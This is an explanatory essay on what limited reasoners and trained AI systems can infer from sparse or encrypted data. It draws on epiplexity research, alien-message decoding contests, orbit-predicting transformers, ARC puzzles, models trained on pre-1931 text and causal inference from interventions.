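Computers often produce random-looking digits by encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and joining the results into one long file. The file has a short description however long it is, because anyone with the encryption program and the key can reproduce it. If the program takes 8,000 bits and the key takes 256, the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 8,256 bits. The bound on Solomonoff induction implies that a reasoner with unlimited computing power would lose no more than about that many bits in predicting the file, whether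 it has a million digits or a billion.

A reasoner with an ordinary computer has to find the *k*-bit key. If she knows the encryption program but can only try keys one by one, she may need 2^*k* trials. For *k* = 40, that is about 1.1 trillion, which would take 18 minutes on a computer that tests a billion keys a second. For *k* = 256, it is about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, which would take the same computer about 4 × 10⁶⁰ years. A billion computers, each a billion times faster, would still need 4 × 10⁴² years.

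More data wouldn't help her, because the first 300 digits almost certainly match only one of the 2²⁵⁶ keys. She also can't find the key by gradually improving a guess. In a well-designed system, a key with one wrong digit produces a file that looks unrelated to the real one.

Nobody has proved that such a system has no shortcut. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that its security depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are quick to compute but take too long to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Cryptographers generally assume that one-way functions exist.

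### Searching through programs

A reasoner who doesn't know the encryption program has to search through possible programs, some of which run forever without printing anything. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a search that never gets stuck on these. It works in rounds. In round *n* it runs every program of up to *n* digits from the beginning, and allows a program of *L* digits 2^(*n* − *L*) steps. In round 10, a program of six digits gets 16 steps and a program of ten digits gets one. The search ends when a program has printed the whole file.

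Since the weights 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, round *n* takes at most 2^*n* steps. If a program of length L can print the file in *t* steps, the search will find it, or another that works, within about

4 × 2^L × *t* steps

The 4 covers the earlier rounds and some rounding up. At a billion steps a second, finding a 40-digit program that runs for 1,000 steps would take at most 51 days. Each further digit doubles that limit, so the limit for an 80-digit program is about 150 billion years.

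The quantity L + log₂ *t* is called Levin complexity. Finzi and colleagues note that a file made from a short key has low Levin complexity, because a short, quick program prints the file. But Levin complexity is roughly the logarithm of the search time, so a value of only 300 bits means a search of about 2³⁰⁰ steps.

### Information that a learner can use

Mutual information takes no account of this work. Encrypted messages from an enemy may have high mutual information with his plans even if nobody can read them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the learner's abilities. They call it V-information, where V is the set of prediction methods the learner can use. Let H_V(Y) be the smallest average loss, in bits, that any of these methods can achieve in predicting Y without seeing X, and let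 H_V(Y|X) be the smallest after seeing X. Then

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is independently up half the time. Together the switches determine whether the lamp is lit, so their mutual information with its state is one bit. A learner that can use only one switch at a time gets zero bits, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whether that switch is up or down. If someone else compares the switches and writes down whether they match, the learner can get the full bit from that note.

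Computation can therefore create V-information, for example by decrypting a message, whereas the data processing inequality rules this out for mutual information. V-information also depends on direction. An ordinary computer can easily calculate the product of two large primes, but it can extract little usable information about the primes from their product.

Xu and colleagues used V-information to work out the order of video frames. They had 10,000 short videos, each with 20 frames of two moving digits, and used a type of neural network as V. The network generally got more information about a frame from its near neighbours than from distant ones, which was enough to recover the order exactly. In other videos, the digits moved without any randomness. Every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so mutual information couldn't show which frames were neighbours. V-information still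 gave the right order for frames less than nine apart. This slightly supports the idea that a reasoner with limited computing power could learn from webcam footage, but the network had thousands of videos to learn from.

One learner may be able to use information that another can't. Xu and colleagues also tested methods for removing sensitive facts, such as a person's race or gender, from data. The methods worked against the kind of network they were designed to defeat, but other networks could recover more of the sensitive facts.

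V-information requires a particular quantity to predict. Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much a learner could get out of data in general. For a given source of data and a limit on running time, they consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and choose the one with the smallest total of

length of the program + average loss in bits

The length of that program is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures how much structure the learner can find. The average loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how much still looks random to the learner. Alternating digits have little of either. A million coin tosses have a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that output from a secure generator has about the same epiplexity and time-bounded entropy as coin tosses for any learner that runs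 in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the size of the problem). The output's ordinary entropy, however, is only *k* bits, the length of the key.

### Simple rules, hard predictions

Data can be unpredictable to a learner with limited computing power even if nobody encrypted them. Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks to predict what a cellular automaton would do to a row of 64 cells, each on or off, after 48 updates. The rule and the starting row determine the result, so a learner who knew both and had enough computing power could predict it with certainty. The networks soon predicted the results of an automaton called rule 15 almost perfectly. They improved slowly on rule 54 for as long as training continued, and made no progress on rule 30.

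In the cellular automaton Rule 30, a cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of two things is true now: its left neighbour is on, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is on. Even when a law is this simple and the data are free of noise, a capable learner may find nothing in the data.

In another experiment, the researchers applied rule 30 only four times, to a row of 32 cells, but hid *h* of the starting cells from the network. The network eventually predicted as well as possible, with *h* bits of uncertainty left. The computing this took grew exponentially with *h*, as in the search for a key. It would grow that way if the network had learned to try all 2^*h* possibilities for the hidden cells.

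A limited learner can also end up with a more complicated account of the data than an unlimited one. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and change when they collide. Networks with too little computing power to work through every update seem to have learned about these patterns, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more. Above a certain amount of computing power, a network that worked through the updates one at a time did better. Its epiplexity was much lower, probably because it had found the short rule. A limited reasoner looking at our world might similarly learn a lot about how objects behave without discovering the laws they obey.

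Finzi and colleagues also compared text, chess games and small colour pictures. The pictures had the most information in total but the least epiplexity. Over 99% of their information looked random to the networks, partly because the exact value of a pixel is hard to predict. These estimates are rough, since one of the two methods typically gave several times as much epiplexity as the other, and the structure a learner finds may not be relevant to her question. Still, the results suggest that a limited learner can get far less from a photograph than its millions of digits would imply.

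Prior knowledge can greatly reduce how much a reasoner has to work out from the data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that a learner who already has a market simulator's code may have little left to learn from the price histories it produces.

### Can people decode an unknown file?

In 2022 a member of LessWrong set a contest to test whether real people could do anything like what the humans do in *That Alien Message*. Participants had to find a short program that would generate a single file of 16,760 bytes, supposedly from aliens. The contest was meant to last two weeks, but a participant posted a complete solution after two days.

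Participants first noticed that every eighth byte had one of only four values, which suggested blocks of eight bytes. When they read each block as a number in the format that computers normally use for decimals, they got 2,095 numbers between about −4 and 4.2, beginning with 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65 and 1.05. Some numbers were half of an earlier one, and many came just before their own negatives. The winner worked out the rest from these clues. The program keeps a queue of numbers and looks at the first two, *x* and *y*. If neither is greater than 2 in size, it removes both and adds three new numbers at the end:

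(*x*, *y*) → (*xy* + 1, *x* − *y*, *y* − *x*)

Otherwise it removes only *x* and adds *x*/2. For example, −0.5 and 0.65 produce the next three numbers in the file, 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The winner's program reproduced the file exactly in fewer than 20 lines.

Levin's search would have been hopeless here, since it might take more than 10⁶⁰ steps even if the program fit in 200 bits. The participants did much better because they could solve the puzzle in parts. They could read the bytes as numbers before they knew the rule, and make sense of the halved numbers before they could explain the negatives. Good encryption prevents this kind of partial success. The contest's author remarked that output from a cryptographic generator would have made the task almost impossible.

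The author thought the puzzle had been too easy, partly because it used a standard number format. The file also contained every number the program had produced, whereas a scientist usually has a few measurements of a much larger system. Each number depended in a simple way on one or two earlier ones. It also helped that the participants knew from the start that a short program existed.

*Challenge*, a harder puzzle by the same author, used a program of similar length that did only whole-number arithmetic and simple logic but took nearly ten minutes to run. Someone who ran each guess to the end could test only 144 a day, or perhaps 14,400 in a faster programming language. The author would have been "shocked" if anyone had solved it, and in May 2024 the discussion below the puzzle still contained no solution. The lack of a solution is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the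 puzzle came soon after the first one and many people may have lost interest.

People have also succeeded with material that nobody designed as a puzzle. ACM Queue describes a challenge in which the setter published the contents of a real computer's memory chip. Solvers were supposed to work from those contents alone, so the setter avoided any processor they might have read about. A group solved it in five days. However, human engineers had made the chip, so it was likely to follow human habits.

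### Messages meant for strangers

In 2016 the astronomer René Heller ran a much larger trial, described in *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018). He posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook and asked people to imagine that the digits had come from a star 50 light years away. The number of digits is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757, so someone who suspects a picture has only a few shapes to try. The right one gives seven pages, each 359 cells wide and 757 high. Two pages list consecutive whole numbers and the primes, to show readers how to read the numbers. The others include pictures with measurements above them.

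After a little over five weeks, Heller had 66 correct submissions from 71 people, including two school students. About half had worked independently, and the rest had help from public discussions. Few submissions were correct until 7 May, when somebody posted a solution online. Heller had also given three hints, including that the digits formed a black-and-white image. The Planetary Habitability Laboratory (2016) reports that about 30 more people sent answers that were not fully correct. Nobody knows how many others tried and gave up, so these figures don't give a success rate.

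Heller points out that the test was easier than a real one. He and his readers shared a scientific education, and his six questions told them what to look for, such as the aliens' height and lifespan. A real message might have several equally good interpretations, or none that its senders intended. An artist, a programmer and a scientist addressed this problem in 2023 with A Sign in Space. According to Scientific American's *Can You Decode an Alien Message?*, the project invited people around the world to interpret a simulated alien signal, which looks like patterns of white dots on a black background.

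Heller's choice of primes resembles that of the Arecibo message, which astronomers beamed into space in 1974. That message has 1,679 digits, or 23 × 73, and Science News notes that it looks like a random mess unless each row has 23. Without this clue, a reasoner may still find a picture's width by trying every width and keeping the one where neighbouring rows match best, because in most pictures a pixel resembles the one directly below it. The mathematician Hector Zenil and his colleagues have developed a more general method, which looks for the dimensions that make a message appear least random.

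These methods don't recover everything. A critic on LessWrong pointed out that comparing neighbouring rows can't distinguish a picture from its mirror image, because the rows match equally well in both. The critic also argued that there were too many possible file formats to test. If each pixel takes 64 binary digits, there are 1,953 ways to divide them among three colour channels, 39,711 for four and 595,665 for five. A computer could easily try that many, but the total for all numbers of channels is 2⁶³, or about nine billion billion. That would be a serious obstacle to a reasoner who had to test every format separately, but the contest showed that someone who notices a pattern repeating every eight bytes can exclude most of them at once.

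### Is compressing data the same as understanding it?

The critic was arguing with another commenter, who believed that predicting a file's next digit well usually amounts to understanding the file. Prediction and compression are closely related, since a digit that a program can predict takes less space to store. The commenter cited the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia, in which a leading program contained a dictionary and rules about capital letters. If aliens recorded a scene in a universe with different physics, the commenter expected the best compression program to include a model of the scene and the sensor, plus a table of corrections. Photographs are a problem for this view because, as the commenter admitted, the programs people actually use to compress them without loss don't model objects in space.

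The critic replied with the example of *telemetry*, the readings that a machine sends back about itself. Suppose a file contains a million bytes of unlabeled telemetry. A compression program may detect that every twentieth byte starts a four-byte number that changes slowly, and use this pattern to make the file much smaller. The number might still be a temperature, a distance or a pressure. If it is a pressure, it might be in kilopascals, pounds per square inch, or a raw voltage count that can't be converted to a pressure without the sensor's calibration table.

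In the contest, compression and understanding went together to some extent. An ordinary zip program reduced the file to about 59% of its size without finding the rule, while the winner's program replaced it with a few hundred characters and accounted for every number. But the numbers didn't measure anything, so there was nothing to understand beyond the rule. The contest supports the claim that people can find hidden structure, but it did not test the critic's claim about meaning.

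Heller's message is a better test, because its numbers did refer to things. The fourth page showed a wave with a number above it, about 1.64 × 10³⁴. Readers knew that the signal's wavelength was 66.3 centimetres, so they could guess that the number stood for that length. The number above the picture of the alien was 3.7 times as large, which made the alien 2.45 metres tall. Heller had based his unit on the constants of nature but scaled it in a way that puzzled some participants. Most of them still got the right lengths from the wavelength.

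The 66.3 centimetres came from the radio wave that supposedly carried the message, which sender and receiver could both measure. Compression could not have supplied this length. A reader with only the digits could have learned that one number was 3.7 times another, but not that either was a length. Such a reader would again face the problem of the bridge rule, and could solve it only with knowledge from outside the file.

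Such a reader can do more than the critic claims. Suppose one column of the telemetry rises and falls in a regular cycle, and the height of its peaks varies over a second cycle 365.24 times as long. Anyone who knows about the Earth will suspect that the column tracks sunlight or temperature, even without a label. Other columns that rise and fall with it then become easier to interpret. A reasoner who had never heard of the Earth would find the same two cycles and could compress the file just as well, but wouldn't learn what the cycles were.

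During the discussion, the critic came to accept that a sender could design a message for strangers to decode. The remaining disagreement was about ordinary recordings, which nobody designs for that purpose. Another commenter thought this mattered less for AI, because people who train an AI on pictures usually give it plain pixel values rather than compressed files. The critic began to prepare a more realistic test file but had trouble deciding which formats would be fair and which would be deliberately obscure.

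## What have trained AI systems recovered from little data?

The people who decoded Heller's message had years of schooling, and nobody could test how they would have done without it. Researchers can choose what a neural network learns from, which makes it easier to see what prior knowledge contributes. They have trained some networks on a single puzzle or a simulated world, and others on much of the text on the internet.

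### Planets without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict where it would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also pick up the law. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote the positions down as long sequences. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to predict each entry from the ones before it. The network had 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the sequences came to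 20 billion tokens (the units such a network reads, in this case coordinates).

The model became very good at predicting the paths of planets, as Kepler was. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its squared error for a planet's next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a guess that the planet would not move.

The researchers then looked at what the network did with a small amount of new data. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. The experimenter who was sure that at most one of a lamp's switches mattered had a strong inductive bias. A learner has a *world-model* if it represents what produces its observations and can use that representation to predict things it hasn't observed. Someone with Newton's world-model would expect a new quantity to depend on masses, distances and velocities,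 and would need only a few examples to work out how.

Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, goes like this:

1. List the facts that determine a planet's motion in Newton's theory, which are the masses and the relative positions and velocities. Together these are the *state*.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and briefly train the network on 100 examples of it.
3. Record what the network then predicts for other orbits.
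4. Do this for 100 invented quantities, and check whether the network regularly gives similar predictions for similar states and different predictions for different ones.

The network did badly. It often gave similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

The researchers also trained the network on 1% of the true force values for the planets of our Solar System, and it predicted the rest poorly. After training it on thousands of other systems, they took five samples of its predictions and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program found a different formula for each sample, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true state, the same program found Newton's law every time.

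Similarly, networks trained on millions of Othello games nearly always predicted legal moves. But predicting moves had only required information about which moves were legal. When the researchers trained one network to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces in ways that left the same moves legal.

### Could the network have found the law?

The comparison favored the simple method, which had the planets' masses. The force depends on a planet's mass, but the positions revealed almost nothing about it to the network. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light bodies fall alike. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from every test orbit, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses. The formula search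 still produced nonsense, so the missing masses can't fully explain the failure.

The way they recorded positions may explain more. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun), into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 units wide. Half of the sequences gave positions a week apart. For a planet like the Earth, the quantity that gave the apple's acceleration, x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁, is then at most about

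(2π/52)² ≈ 0.015 astronomical units

or roughly one bin. For a planet twenty times as far from a similar star, it is 1/400 of that. Three neighbouring positions therefore contained hardly any usable information about the force, while a long stretch of orbit showed its shape clearly. A network trained on such data had good reason to rely on the shape.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, also examined the bins, but for a different reason. A transformer starts with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. They inspected the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it had learned this only roughly. The best match between its codes and the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, which makes it hard to calculate distances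 accurately.

They made three changes in a simpler version of the problem. First, they gave the network plain coordinates instead of bins. Its small errors then built up as it predicted further ahead, and the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Second, they added random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. It then predicted well, but by fitting ellipses, as Kepler had. Third, they limited how many past positions it could use. In Newton's theory, the last two positions are enough to determine the next one if the time between them is short.

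To find out what the network was calculating, they searched its internal values for a weighted sum that tracked the force, and for others that tracked the measurements of the ellipse:

| Past positions available | Match with the force (R²) | Match with the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Finding the acceleration inside the network is not very surprising. The network must predict a third position from two, and a simple sum of three positions a short time apart gives the acceleration, so a network that predicts well almost has to contain it. The overall strength of the force isn't a simple sum of the positions, so finding it inside the network is better evidence.

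The researchers also chose a limit of two because they knew what kind of law they were looking for. They say that their method requires this knowledge and that the network never outputs an equation. Every orbit in their data had the same star at its centre, which left less to discover.

The network with 100 positions made more accurate predictions because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. This suggests that better prediction doesn't always mean better understanding. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations.

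The networks in both studies had many orbits to learn from before the researchers tested them, so neither study is about learning a law from little data in the ordinary sense. That experience could have helped them learn more from a few new examples, as it does for the learner who has emptied many bags of marbles. The first network trained on 20 billion tokens and still couldn't do this, so a large amount of data doesn't automatically produce a prior that is useful for new questions.

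### One puzzle at a time

A network can also start with no data except the problem it has to solve. The ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. In one puzzle, a green line has to reach a red one by turning whenever it hits a wall.

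Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built a system called CompressARC that trains a fresh network on each puzzle and nothing else. The network has only 76,000 parameters. It turns a table of numbers, which starts out random, into all the grids of the puzzle, including the missing one. For about 20 minutes, training reduces the total of

bits needed to specify the table + bits needed to correct errors in the known grids

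The missing grid adds nothing to the total, whatever it contains. The network fills it in as a by-product of finding a short description of the other grids. This is the idea behind Solomonoff induction, but the method gradually adjusts a network instead of searching through all programs, which is infeasible.

In one puzzle, lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each box depends on its position. After 50 rounds of training, the network had copied the dividing lines into its answer. After 200 it was filling the spaces with blobs of colour, and by 350 the boxes around the edge had the right colours. Liao and Gu examined the finished table and found almost all of its parts empty. The remaining parts recorded where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

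With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. An ordinary image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75%. CompressARC could learn from a handful of examples because of the knowledge built into its design. Liao and Gu built the network so that swapping colours, or turning or flipping the grids, makes no difference unless something in the puzzle makes it matter. They also gave it built-in operations, such as shifting a pattern by one cell. They used the benchmark's training puzzles to improve this design, though the network itself never trained on them. This may be part of why it solved a higher share of those puzzles, 34.75%.

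Compression may therefore explain less of the success than the system's name suggests. The system minimises a total that leaves out its network's 76,000 parameters, but a program that printed the grids would have to include them. The largest grid allowed, 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, takes at most 900 × log₂ 10 ≈ 3,000 bits to store directly. Even at one bit per parameter, the network would take up as much space as 25 such grids, more than a typical puzzle contains, so the system doesn't find the shortest program for the puzzle.

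Systems with more knowledge do far better. In Liao and Gu's comparison, a search through hand-written rules solved 40% without any training, and OpenAI's o3, trained on internet-scale text, solved 87.5%. (The three scores come from different sets of puzzles.) The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has since verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in July 2026, 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The best systems now solve almost all the puzzles, so CompressARC is interesting mainly for how little data it uses.

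### What stored knowledge adds

Working out where a photograph was taken shows how knowledge turns small clues into a conclusion. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, or 1.5 million squares ten kilometres across. If all are equally likely, identifying one takes log₂ 1,500,000 ≈ 20.5 bits. Suppose the picture shows cars driving on the left, as they do in a quarter of the squares, a shop sign in a script found in one sixteenth of those, and a roadside post of a type found in one eighth of the squares that still fit. These clues provide 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 bits and leave about 2,900 squares. A readable place name might supply the remaining 11.5 bits.

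Each fraction has to be a share of the squares left by the earlier clues, because the clues overlap. If everyone who used that script also drove on the left, the cars would add nothing once the reasoner had read the sign. A reasoner who didn't know where people drive on the left would get no bits from the cars, however sharp the picture was. An AI system trained on millions of captioned photographs can draw on many such facts, but it might also have seen the same picture before. A fair test needs new photographs, with any location data removed from the files.

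Stored knowledge helps only if the reasoner recognises where it applies. Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models 450 positions of a planet orbiting its sun, with an "outcome" attached to ten of them, and asked for the other outcomes without mentioning that these were gravitational forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law of gravitation surely appeared many times in all three models' training data.

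One outcome would have been enough for someone who made the connection. In the example that the researchers print, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The squared distance is about 728, so for an inverse-square law the constant is

2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728 ≈ 0.0212

A second known outcome gives the same constant to within a tenth of a percent. At the last position in the example, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, and the predicted outcome is 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The experiment used only five solar systems, and newer models may do better. But it shows that how much someone can infer from a single measurement can depend on whether they think of the right law.

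*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a more direct test of how much depends on recognition. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of rival scientific accounts and asked which of the two was a *reinterpretation*. Three pairs came from history, such as Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, and the researchers made up two more. With the original names, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name with a neutral label but kept the statistics, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance.

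Relativity was the exception, where the model scored 100% with or without the original names. The formula (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is so distinctive that the model could recognise it under any labels. Excluding relativity, the model was right in only about 35% of the relabelled trials. Remembered history doesn't explain the whole difference. The original names also helped with the two made-up pairs, where the score fell from 83% to 25% without them, so the words themselves must have contained clues.

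### Models that have read only old books

If a model already knows the answer, its success shows little about what the evidence supports. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern language model to act as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date doesn't reliably remove what it learned about later events, especially when those events are only indirectly connected to the question. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone.

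*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest language models trained only on old text. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. One experiment comes close to testing what such models can learn about an unfamiliar world from a few examples. The researchers showed them some short programs in Python, which dates from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. Given a hundred attempts at each problem, the models solved a few. In one case, Talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and had to write one to decode it. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus, so that each letter moved back five places.

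All the correct programs were either one line long or slight changes to an example. Levine and colleagues think one change, of a single character, suggests some grasp of inverse operations. That seems fair, though a hundred attempts might also produce such a change by luck. The models trained on old text improved slowly as they got larger. Models of the same design trained on modern web text did much better, as one would expect, since that text includes code.

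Later knowledge is difficult to keep out of the training data. A file may carry the wrong date, or an old book may have a modern introduction. Talkie's makers filtered their collection for anachronisms, but information about the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany still reached the model. The makers also used modern Claude models to help train it for conversation, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behavior.

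*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduced a model called TypewriterLM and tested it for such leaks with questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff is a sign of leakage. The paper also measured how many bits the model needed to encode descriptions of events. This number should rise when the descriptions go beyond what the model has read, and it did rise near the cutoff. But a modern model chose the events and scored the answers, which favours events that modern models know about. A correct answer about an event before the cutoff may also come from a later book, so neither check can show that a collection is free of later text.

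Conversely, a model may fail for reasons unconnected with the evidence. Nearly all digital copies of old text come from software that reads scanned pages, and these copies are full of mistakes. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies that people had typed out. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. More accurate modern software tended to insert modern facts into the text.

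### The Einstein test

According to *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested early in 2026 giving an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it produced general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He meant this as a test for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

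Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) had already proposed a more general version in *The Einstein Test*, as a practical way to recognise superintelligence. In a later version, also titled *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) describe how it might work. A committee of experts would pick a past breakthrough without telling the system's developers. The system would then receive a collection of everything known up to that point and nothing later, which it could train on and consult during the test. This secrecy is sensible, since developers who knew the target could prepare the system for it. But it means they would have to train a system that excludes later knowledge of every breakthrough the committee might choose. The researchers acknowledge that preparing the collection would be far from trivial.

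In a small attempt called Machina Mirabilis, Michael Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He reported partial successes, with caveats. The model has a quarter of Talkie's parameters and had about a twelfth as much text, so its failures are weak evidence. Successes in this kind of test are also hard to interpret. Physicists in 1900 had thousands of experimental results to consider and didn't know which ones would matter. Whoever prompts a model with the two or three results that later proved decisive has already solved part of the problem by choosing them.

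The cutoff date also determines what the test can show. Talkie can't be used for the Einstein test, because its books go up to 1930 and many of them discuss relativity. A model with Hassabis's cutoff would have much of the background to general relativity in its training text, since Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907. But he wrote those papers in German, so a model trained only on English text might miss most of that background.

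A successful model would still have needed a large amount of data, since twenty-two billion tokens is far more than any person could read. The decisive evidence would be a small part of that data, though, and the model would have to notice which few facts conflicted with one another. It would be in a much better position than a superintelligence with three frames of an apple and no other knowledge, because its data would include Mercury's orbit and the behaviour of light. Leakage remains a serious worry. The model in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* easily recognised relativity from a formula, so one stray modern footnote with the right equation might be enough to reveal the theory.

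*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also recommends testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. Those laws would not appear in any old book, and researchers could let the system run experiments or limit it to a few observations. The essay adds that AI systems might succeed in artificial worlds and on historical tests and still find no new theories about the real world. That would suggest that the limits of AI are not the only obstacle, and that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated to find or impossible to test.

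### Did general relativity need a leap?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that language models would fail for a deeper reason than a shortage of text. He starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. The scientist makes an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, then deduces consequences from them. Zahavy grants that AI is good at induction, which he describes as finding statistical patterns, and is quickly mastering deduction. But he says it lacks *abduction*, the invention of a new hypothesis that would explain the facts. His main example is general relativity. Because Einstein found it when observations were scarce, Zahavy concludes that compressing data can't be the whole of scientific creativity.

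The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the best explanation from a list, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can invent a cause nobody has yet put into words. He concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

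He is right that the data on gravity were scarce. Apart from the drift in Mercury's orbit and the fact that all bodies fall alike, almost nothing suggested that Newton's theory needed replacing. But a reasoner can also look for patterns in laws. By 1907 physicists had one theory in which nothing travels faster than light and another in which gravity acts instantly at any distance. Finding a single theory that agrees with both wherever they had succeeded is a kind of compression, even without new measurements. This description fits Yudkowsky's account, in which Einstein learned from the known laws what laws tend to look like. Scarce observations alone therefore don't rule out induction, though this doesn't explain how Einstein found the right theory.

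It is also hard to distinguish choosing among existing ideas from inventing new ones. Riemann's geometry of curved spaces had been in print for decades, and accelerating rooms were easy to imagine. Einstein's idea of combining them was new, but a system that tried many combinations of existing ideas might have come across it. Zahavy's argument can't settle whether the system would have recognised the combination as promising, which has to be tested by experiment.

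Hassabis's version of the test wouldn't settle it either. With a cutoff of 1911, the training text could already include the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, one of the assumptions Zahavy thinks a machine couldn't invent. If the model produced general relativity, he could reply that it had only done the part he already concedes. To test Zahavy's claim, the text would have to stop before 1907. Hla's collection does, but the test would also need a much larger model than his, and probably a lot of German text.

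## Can reasoning take the place of experiments?

Talkie and the other models trained on old text could learn only from what people had already recorded. A learner limited to existing records can't answer some simple questions, no matter how long the records are or how well it reasons, because the answers depend on what would happen if someone intervened.

### Which light controls the other?

Suppose a locked cabinet has a red light and a green light on the front. A night watchman checks them once a night for 1,000 nights and gets these totals:

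| | Green on | Green off |
|---|---|---|
| Red on | 400 | 100 |
| Red off | 100 | 400 |

Perhaps the red light controls the green one. If red comes on at random half the time, and green does the same as red on 80% of nights, both should be on with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and red alone with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. That fits the table. But if green controls red in the same way, the probabilities are the same. The likelihood ratio is 1 every night, so even a million nights would give no information about which light controls the other.

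The watchman then finds a switch that sets the red light by hand and affects nothing else directly. Each night he tosses a coin to decide whether to turn it on, so that his choice has nothing to do with whatever else affects the green light. If red controls green, the lights should still match on 80% of nights. If green controls red, he has overridden the connection, and they should match on only 50%. Suppose they match on 16 nights out of 20. This multiplies the odds that red controls green by

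(0.8/0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2/0.5)⁴ ≈ 47

Twenty nights of interfering have given him about 5.6 bits.

If the lights had matched on only ten nights, he could have concluded that red doesn't control green, but not that green controls red, because a hidden timer might control both. If each light matched the timer on about 89% of nights, the original table would look the same. To rule the timer in or out, he would have to set the green light by hand too.

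### When is watching enough?

An observer can sometimes work out the direction of cause and effect without touching anything, but only with an extra assumption. The most familiar assumption is that causes come before their effects. If a red light always comes on a second before a green one, the green light isn't turning on the red one, though a timer might be turning on both.

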